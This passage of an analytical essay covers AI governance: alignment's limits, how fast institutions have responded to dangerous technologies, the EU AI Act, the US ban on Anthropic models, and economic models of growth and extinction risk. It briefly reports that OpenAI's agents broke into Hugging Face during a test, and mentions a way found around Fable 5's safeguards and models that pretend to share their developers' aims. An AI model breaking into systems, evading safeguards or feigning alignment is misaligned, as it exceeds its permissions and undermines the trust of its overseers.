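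Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its history is only a partial test of what would happen if AI did nearly all the work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out conflict, resistance and people's ability to organise. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them might likewise mobilise long before it does.

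This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and states to use AI-powered surveillance to stop protests before they have any effect. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but this gives them power only while employers and armies need them. People have the most power to resist in the early years, when there is the least evidence of harm.

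Nobody knows yet how likely this scenario is, and it depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly every job. It is still a good argument that aligning each system would not be enough, because the scenario could happen however well each system followed its instructions.

### Is alignment work harmful?

The claim that alignment is not enough is well supported. Even if Nielsen is wrong about cheap weapons, obedient systems could still serve a dictator, arrive too late to help with a treaty, or make most people unnecessary to their governments. The best counterargument is that a benevolent superintelligence would prevent all of this, but that would require much more than alignment as developers now practise it. Someone would have to choose the system's values, and the system would need power over every rival.

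Nielsen also makes the stronger claim that much alignment work is harmful. In a June 2025 postscript, he denied wanting developers to leave AI unaligned. He compared alignment to arm strength, which swimmers need, though they will swim worse if they train nothing else. But he also wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He added that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

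Nielsen's main example is RLHF, which the researcher Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, and Nielsen thinks ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that RLHF made little difference to companies' revenue at the time because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. One commenter disagreed and guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mostly because of RLHF.

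That figure was a guess, and it measures ChatGPT's whole effect. The harm done by RLHF research depends on how much later a similar product would have appeared without it. Another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suspected that someone else would have developed RLHF, and thought the team behind ChatGPT would have built it or something equally good. If that would have taken six more months, the research sped up the race by at most six months. The example shows that alignment research can speed up AI, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

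Nielsen's case also contains a tension. He says that companies will always find people to do profitable safety work, so one more researcher adds little benefit. But if someone else would have done the same work, that researcher also adds little harm.

Whether alignment research does more harm than good depends on how much it lowers the risk of losing control of AI and how much it raises other risks by bringing powerful AI forward. Nobody has measured either. Suppose it lowers the chance of losing control by two percentage points but brings powerful AI forward by a year. It does net harm only if losing that year of preparation adds more than two points to all the other risks combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe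 loss of power. If those estimates are roughly right, there is a large risk for alignment research to reduce, and the claim that it is harmful overall is unproven.

The claim is more plausible for work that mainly helps a product sell sooner. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, though he concedes that even defensive work increasingly relies on those companies' products. Alignment projects differ a great deal by that test. Training a chatbot to be more agreeable mostly helps the company that sells it. A reliable way to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims might earn the company little, and outside inspectors could also use it.

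## How fast have institutions responded to dangerous technologies?

Even if every AI system followed its instructions, governments would still have to deal with misuse, rivalry between states and concentrated power. How well they manage depends partly on how soon they act. They took between three and thirty years to act on three well-known technologies of the last century.

The table shows these response lags and adds mirror bacteria, where the response is still under way. Early rules have their own column because they often came well before a working safeguard.

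| Technology | First credible warning | Early rule | First working safeguard | Years from warning to safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1940, memorandum by two physicists | 1946, US Atomic Energy Act | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 30 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, scientists' letter in *Science* | 1974, voluntary pause | 1976, US guidelines | 3 |
| CFCs | 1974, paper in *Nature* | 1978, US ban on most aerosol uses | 1989, Montreal Protocol in force | 15 |
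| Mirror bacteria | 2024, warning by 38 scientists | 2026, US ban on federal funding | None tested yet | Under 2 to the early rule |

### Why some responses were quick

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium might make a bomb that could destroy the centre of a large city. They saw no effective defence against it. Britain responded by starting a weapons programme. In January 1946 six countries resolved that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By then the United States had dropped atomic bombs on two cities, and many governments wanted to keep the option of building their own. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970.

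Most of that thirty-year delay arose because powerful states wanted the bomb, so faster drafting would have saved little time. The treaty has only partly worked. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including four outside the treaty. The treaty helped hold the number down, but so did alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

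Biologists dealt with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, about ten times faster. In 1973 researchers published a letter asking for a study of the hazards. The following year Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out safety precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976.

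The people who understood the danger were also doing the experiments, and most of them knew one another. NIH paid for much of the work, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, without waiting for Congress. But the guidelines did not bind private companies. Nobody can say how many accidents the guidelines prevented, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, and NIH soon began to relax the rules.

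Governments took longer to act on CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and manufacturers switched to pump sprays and other propellants with little trouble. Refrigeration was harder to change, and international talks moved slowly. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before researchers had settled what caused the loss.

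A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to have substitutes to sell. Even so, the original Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, once they saw that the substitutes worked.

Scientists raised the alarm about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, before anyone could make them. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they raised it in December 2024, published a 299-page technical report, and thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away. Nineteen months later, the US government banned federal funding for work to create such organisms.

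A cohesive profession backed the response to mirror bacteria, as it had the response to recombinant DNA. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass, two synthetic biologists who had begun work on a mirror cell, call for such research to stop. Stopping would also sacrifice little. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria, which appear to offer no substantial benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

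But the ban is narrow. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, as an example of making a biological agent more dangerous. According to another footnote, stopping such work at all American organisations would take further legislation. Agencies had 180 days to write their own guidance, and purely computational design of new organisms mostly remains legal.

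*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new policy considers an experiment's possible consequences. This should help the policy stay relevant for longer, because a list is unlikely to include organisms that don't exist yet. But a broad definition can also restrict useful research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

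The short lag also depends on the starting date. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Twenty-seven years later, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Counting from 1992, even the early rule took 34 years, longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

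The later date is defensible. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until mirror life began to look possible. The same reason would apply to many future technologies. If people study a danger seriously only once the technology seems possible, they will have much less time to act on their findings when a field suddenly speeds up.

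Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI products, which makes AI easier to regulate, as it did with CFCs. In other ways AI is harder to regulate. Refrigerators work well enough without CFCs, but customers who choose a more capable AI model often want the extra capability itself. Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Governments also want it for strategic reasons, as they once wanted nuclear weapons. The London research institute Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that open confidential models to outsiders. It expects durable international rules to emerge only after a crisis, if at all.

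### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before most governments had considered a comprehensive law. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and placing strict duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. That approach suits single-purpose programs but not a chatbot that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus.

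OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the draft was still under negotiation. The European Parliament responded by adding duties for developers of the large general-purpose models behind such products. Chatham House notes that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken these duties. The final text requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

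| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | 63 |
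| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses begin | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | 87 |

Negotiators took only about a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for a kind of product that the original draft had hardly considered. They could move this quickly because they already had a bill before them. A parliament starting from nothing would first have had to argue about definitions, agencies and penalties.

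Most of the time since then has gone into putting the law into practice. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act itself.

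The length of tasks that AI systems can complete gives some idea of what changed in the meantime. METR originally estimated that it doubled about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pace in coding, where AI agents went from reliably completing some tasks of under 10 minutes to some of about half an hour in a single year. With a lag *L* of 63 months and a doubling time *T* of seven, the growth during the lag is

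2^(*L*/*T*) = 2^(63/7) = 2^9 = 512.

If a model could complete a one-minute task when the Commission proposed the Act, models in the same series would be able to complete tasks of about eight and a half hours by the time the Commission could enforce the rules. Danger would not grow in proportion to this 512-fold increase in task length, because a model that can work for a whole day may be no better at designing a virus, and some short tasks can do enormous harm.

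The factor also depends heavily on which dates are used. The 2021 draft barely dealt with general-purpose models, so the release of ChatGPT is arguably a fairer starting point, which gives a lag of 44 months and a factor of about 78. Ending the count in August 2025, when companies first had legal duties, shortens the lag by another year and reduces the factor to about 24. The comparison works even less well for the Omnibus. Its 16-month delay corresponds to a factor of about five in task length, but software that sorts job applications can discriminate just as badly on short tasks as on long ones.

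The Commission can now demand information from developers, test their models and fine them, but these powers are not yet a working safeguard. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on New York Times reporting. The Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel on the most advanced models only in June 2026. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

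Chatham House compares the €1 billion it says the EU allocated for implementing and enforcing the Act with an industry estimate that the largest data-centre companies would spend $527 billion in 2026. The comparison is not very informative, since a regulator can inspect a factory without spending as much as the factory cost to build. The shortage of staff matters more, because an agency that cannot test models itself has to rely on what developers choose to report.

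The Act has influenced companies even without a fine. Most major AI developers agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties on transparency, safety and security. For companies that were willing to comply, the lag was therefore shorter than the enforcement date suggests, though it may be longer for the others.

### States, Congress and a letter from Washington

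The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but individual states have acted sooner. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes laws in New York and California that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to state officials. New York's legislature passed its law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and its main duties begin in January 2027. Illinois has gone further and will require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors. Publishing a plan does little if the plan is poor or the company ignores it, and an auditor can at least check for both problems.

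A state's laws can have effects well beyond its borders, because a developer will rarely build a separate model for New York. But Congress could override them. A December 2026 Associated Press report carried by WPXI found that lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should replace the state ones, or on which proposals a federal law should include. Parekh cites a bipartisan bill to require safety tests, which two House members drafted in April and which had not advanced five months later. In September President Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external audits.

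The executive branch can act within days. On 2 June 2026, Trump issued an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for testing 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anthropic gave the government an early look at its next model. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

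The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the restrictions four days later. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

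Export-control officials can move this fast because they can write to one company instead of drafting a rule for an industry. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that officials had written to Nvidia the year before about sales of certain products to China. Congress has also exempted export controls from the public consultation that most federal rules require, and from the usual route for challenging an agency's decision in court.

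### What the speed cost

Anthropic had released the models at most ten days before the ban. If task length doubles every seven months, it grows by about 3 per cent in ten days. By that measure the ban was the fastest response described here, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it made anyone safer.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government may have had better evidence that it could not publish. But the public does not know what removed the danger in 18 days if it was serious, and a minor danger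 was little reason to take a product away from a very large number of people.

The decision also hurt other countries. Chatham House points out that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. The ban was meant to keep a dangerous tool from attackers, but it also shut out foreign government institutes that test AI and foreign security specialists who could have used the model to find and repair weaknesses.

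The legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman had described the underlying problem a year earlier in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). They argue that presidents increasingly regulate the economy through foreign-affairs, national-security and emergency powers, partly because courts supervise these less strictly. They find the result less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. The June episode fits all three criticisms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that rarely asks for more regulation, cited it as a reason for Congress to pass an AI law. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

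Some of this instability is useful. Officials who can reverse a decision in 18 days can correct a mistake quickly, and Collingridge would have counted that in their favour. But they can just as easily drop a sound restriction after a few phone calls, and because they publish no reasons, outsiders can't tell which has happened. Companies also learn less from a private letter than from a rule. After June 2026 a developer knew that the government might withdraw a model, but not what would make it do so.

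### What the lags leave out

Four cases cannot establish how fast institutions usually respond. Three of them are famous partly because they ended in a treaty or guidelines, and a danger that governments never addressed has no final date to put in the table. Including leaded petrol would make the record look much worse. American public health experts warned about it in the 1920s, the United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. But a list of delays also omits the many false alarms that regulators rightly ignored.

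The cases do not show a trend either. In chronological order, the lags are 30 years, three years, 15 years, and under two years, the last for a funding ban that has not yet been shown to work. This record is too short to confirm or refute the worry about AI, which is that institutions will fail to speed up as doubling times fall. It does show that a government's motives can matter more than its procedures.

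Another objection is that some existing law usually applies to a new technology. A person who uses AI to break into a computer commits the same crime as one who does it by hand. Authors who accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books to train its models sued under ordinary copyright law, and about a year later, in 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Measuring the time from the first warning to the first *AI* law would miss that response.

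Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that governments can stretch old laws to cover new technologies, but think this creates "regulatory debt", much as hurried fixes make software harder to change later. Their main example is American privacy law. Congress passed a law on video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history, but never passed a general privacy law for companies. The Federal Trade Commission had to fill the gap with its power over unfair or deceptive conduct. Old law works best where the harm is familiar and small enough that someone can sue afterwards.

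The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that "law lagging behind technology" describes a single problem. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she distinguishes four situations that people tend to conflate: a new activity may need a new rule, judges may be unsure how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little because it was written with older technology in mind, or a rule may have lost its purpose.

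Recent AI law contains examples of several of these. The Omnibus added a new rule for a new activity by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The AI Act covers too little of what happens inside a laboratory because it exempts research. The recombinant DNA guidelines regulated too much because NIH was slow to lift some restrictions after evidence had weakened the case for them.

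Her distinctions affect what a shorter lag would achieve. A court can settle an unclear rule in one judgment, and a legislature can repeal an outdated one without creating an agency. Regulating dangerous AI research before a model is released is harder, because someone has to write a new rule, hire people who can test the models and get access to the laboratory. The AI Act's 63-month timeline covers writing the rule much better than it covers hiring testers or getting access.

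## Is faster progress more dangerous than slower progress?

Slowing technology down could give institutions more time to develop safeguards, but it would also prolong existing dangers. Every extra decade with today's nuclear arsenals is another decade in which someone could use them, and a society that advances slowly waits longer for better vaccines and other protection. Economists and philosophers have built models to compare these effects. The results differ mainly because the models use different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how quickly people respond to it.

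### Time in danger and steps into danger

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished "state risk", which comes from being in a dangerous condition, from "step risk", which comes from the change to a new one. State risk accumulates with time, like the chance of an accidental nuclear war. An example of step risk is the small chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord's term for step risk is "transition risk".

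Suppose the world faces a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year until new technology makes it safe in 200 years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is

1 − e^(−0.001 × 200) ≈ 18 per cent.

If the world could get there in 100 years, the risk would be only 9.5 per cent. But moving faster might add a transition risk *q*. The chance of coming through safely is then 0.905 × (1 − *q*) on the fast route and 0.819 on the slow one, so the fast route is safer only if *q* is below about 9.5 per cent.

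Some models include no penalty for speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models transition risk as depending on how far AI capability advances, not how fast, so going slower only adds state risk. This seems to understate the danger of moving quickly, since a laboratory in a hurry may skip tests.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the hazard rate as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. If progress is twice as fast, the yearly hazard is 2^*ζ* times as high but lasts half as long, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1). Faster progress therefore raises total risk if *ζ* is greater than 1 and lowers it if *ζ* is less than 1.

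| *ζ* | What it means | Total risk if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Danger comes only from technologies that already exist | Half |
| 1 | Each new technology carries a fixed risk, however quickly it follows the last | Unchanged |
| 2 | Each new technology is more dangerous when people hurry | Double |

The real world probably contains a mixture of dangers. Suppose existing dangers contribute a hazard of 0.2 at today's speed, as in the 200-year example, and dangers with *ζ* = 2 contribute another 0.05. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard.

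| Speed relative to today | Hazard from existing dangers | Hazard from haste | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.4 | 0.025 | 35 per cent |
| Same | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22 per cent |
| Twice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18 per cent |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.2 | 22 per cent |
| Ten times | 0.02 | 0.5 | 41 per cent |

With these invented numbers, doubling the pace would make the world safer, but fitting a century of progress into a decade would make it much more dangerous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

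### Why a richer society might become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

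They then let society respond. Let *A* be the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and *x* the share of it that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky products, for instance, or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*,

where *k* sets the overall level of danger. The exponent *α* is positive, so better technology always raises the hazard unless people give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that *β* is greater than *α*, which makes safety affordable. In their illustration *α* = 1 and *β* = 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and put the gains into safety, *x* halves and the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

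Whether people choose safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number *γ*. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth 1/2^*γ* as much, or about a third as much if *γ* = 1.5. Survival becomes more valuable as people grow richer, because they have better lives to lose. A poor society therefore accepts new dangers in return for higher living standards, while a rich one gives up some consumption to reduce them. The hazard rises and then falls, in an inverted U that economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution.

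In the simulation, technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent, and it peaks around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of surviving all later man-made dangers is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these dates and percentages are not forecasts. The hazard also falls very slowly, eventually by 0.4 per cent a year, and takes about 170 years to halve, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

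Long-term survival is possible in the model only if *γ* is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, too slowly for the total hazard to stay finite, and below 1 it never approaches zero. If *β* is no greater than *α*, people cannot achieve lasting safety without giving up nearly all consumption. In a related result from Aschenbrenner's early version of the paper, a catastrophe is unavoidable if risk grows too strongly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

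The idea that safety is a luxury comes partly from *Life and Growth* (2016) by Charles Jones, the economist who helped develop the weak-links model. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), researchers in Jones's model can work on ordinary technology or on safety, and as a society grows richer, it shifts towards safety even if this slows growth. As evidence, Jones cited the much larger share of spending that now goes to health care.

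That is better evidence about private safety than about the safety of humanity. A patient who pays for heart surgery gets the benefit, while someone who pays to prevent a pandemic mostly protects other people. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation, as well as spending that also prevents smaller disasters.

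### How much risk would be worth taking?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, final version 2024), Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. He supposes that the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, against a gain of 10 per cent. On these assumptions, society should keep running the AI until growing wealth has raised the value of a year of life to ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

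| *γ* | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 per cent |

The optimal risk is eight times as high at *γ* = 1 as at *γ* = 2, and economists regard both values as reasonable. The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost is 12 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is still 10 per cent, so society should switch the AI off at once in every case. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

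With *γ* above 1, even unlimited wealth has limited value. At *γ* = 2, Jones's assumptions put today's standard of living at 6 on a scale where infinite consumption scores 7. Infinite wealth would then justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 in 7. In Jones's analysis, AI that helps people live much longer can justify much larger risks, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

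Jones's model is about when to stop using AI, not how fast to progress. In the model, all the risk comes from using AI, so society is perfectly safe once it stops. If other dangers remained after stopping, and AI could reduce them, the best stopping point would come later. If a delay gave researchers time to make AI safer, it could be worth waiting before using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* to include such pauses, but a coding error hid some of the best solutions. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was optimal in some cases.

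### Learning before adopting

Developing a technology quickly does not require people to adopt it quickly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology when people are still learning how dangerous it is. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster.

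A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 this year and *G* next year, where *G* is larger the faster it improves. There is a 10 per cent chance that it turns out to be dangerous, and anyone who has already adopted it then suffers irreversible damage of 4*G* next year instead of the benefit. Adopting now brings an expected

1 + 0.9*G* − 0.1 × 4*G* = 1 + 0.5*G*.

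Someone who waits a year misses the first benefit but finds out whether the technology is safe, and gets 0.9*G* on average. If *G* = 2, adopting now brings 2.0 and waiting brings 1.8. If *G* = 3, adopting now brings 2.5 and waiting brings 2.7. Faster improvement makes this year's benefit small compared with what people could lose by committing too early.

Without regulation, firms adopt new technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same policy to every sector would help but would generally not be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes one of their suggestions, a tax combined with rules that keep the technology out of sectors where mistakes would be most harmful. Caution can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible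 extension of product liability law.

The argument for gradual adoption is compatible with that of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who expect growth to reduce risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Gradual adoption helps most when people can watch a technology in a few sectors before the rest adopt it. It helps much less against a weapon that does its damage the first time someone uses it.

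### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares them to heart patients deciding whether to have a risky operation, because everyone will eventually die without better medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If *p* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

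(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom also calculates how long to delay launch while researchers make the system safer. The waits tend to be short when safety improves either very fast or hardly at all. They are longest in between, because more waiting keeps making the system safer, but only gradually. His most practical suggestion is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

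In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reaction is understandable, since a 97 per cent threshold leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom did not analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, and he emphasises in his paper's introduction that the best overall timing also depends on factors the paper does not cover.

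That choice of standpoint can decide the answer. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) implies that launching AGI should be delayed as long as another year's wait raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the annual background hazard. For example, launching now might carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, which halves with every ten years of safety research. If the background hazard is an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait about 28 years, until the launch risk is about 1.4 per cent. But people with 40 years to live who consider only their own survival should launch immediately, because their background hazard is their own death, at about 2.5 per cent a year. Binder likewise worried that selfish people would take larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

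Both calculations assume that time makes AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that whether a company can meet both a risk limit and a competitive deadline can depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the paper's scenario, the last and most capable model is about 57 times as dangerous as a chosen monthly limit allows. Safety research would need at least 17 months to close that gap, even with all of the company's computing power, and the company has 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months, and the company could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

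Gan's most promising plan devotes all computing power to safety at first, then follows the original development path with the larger supply of computing power available by then. At the lowest research productivity that lets the plan stay within both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The 75 per cent comes from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is better evidence of how the plan works than of how large the danger is. A delay without safety research would leave people living with dangerous models for longer.

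### Does the danger ever pass?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth depends on risk eventually falling towards zero. People who expect this to happen say that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. They think humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but is not yet wise or rich enough to prevent it.

If the hazard instead stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, civilisation would last 1,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that people had mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it strongly. The objection is serious because the same writers often argue that technology has made the world more dangerous so far, so they need a reason to expect it to make the world safer later.

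Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in part that acceleration cannot do lasting harm, whether or not the danger eventually passes. If it never passes, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and if it does, reaching safety sooner helps. But people also care *when* a catastrophe happens. A society that stopped at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would last twice as long on average as one that rushed ahead and got stuck at 0.2 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when *γ* is below 1.

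Even in their own example, which eventually ends in safety, faster growth raises the risk at first. If technology improved by 4 per cent a year instead of 2, the risk over the next ten years would rise from about 1.10 to 1.22 per cent, assuming people did not start giving up consumption for safety during that time. For someone who doubts the later safety, nothing would offset that extra risk.

The rest of their reply relies on the wealth effect. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft, and they believe the current one withstands his criticism. The model gives a reason why people would want more safety as they grow richer, but it assumes that they will be able to buy it, because it assumes that *β* is greater than *α*. Vaccines and disease monitoring fit this assumption well. Nuclear weapons fit it badly, because there is still no dependable defence to buy.

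### Nobody plans for humanity as a whole

The model has a single planner who weighs consumption against the survival of civilisation, while the real world has about 200 governments. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments underinvest in preventing extinction because much of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born.

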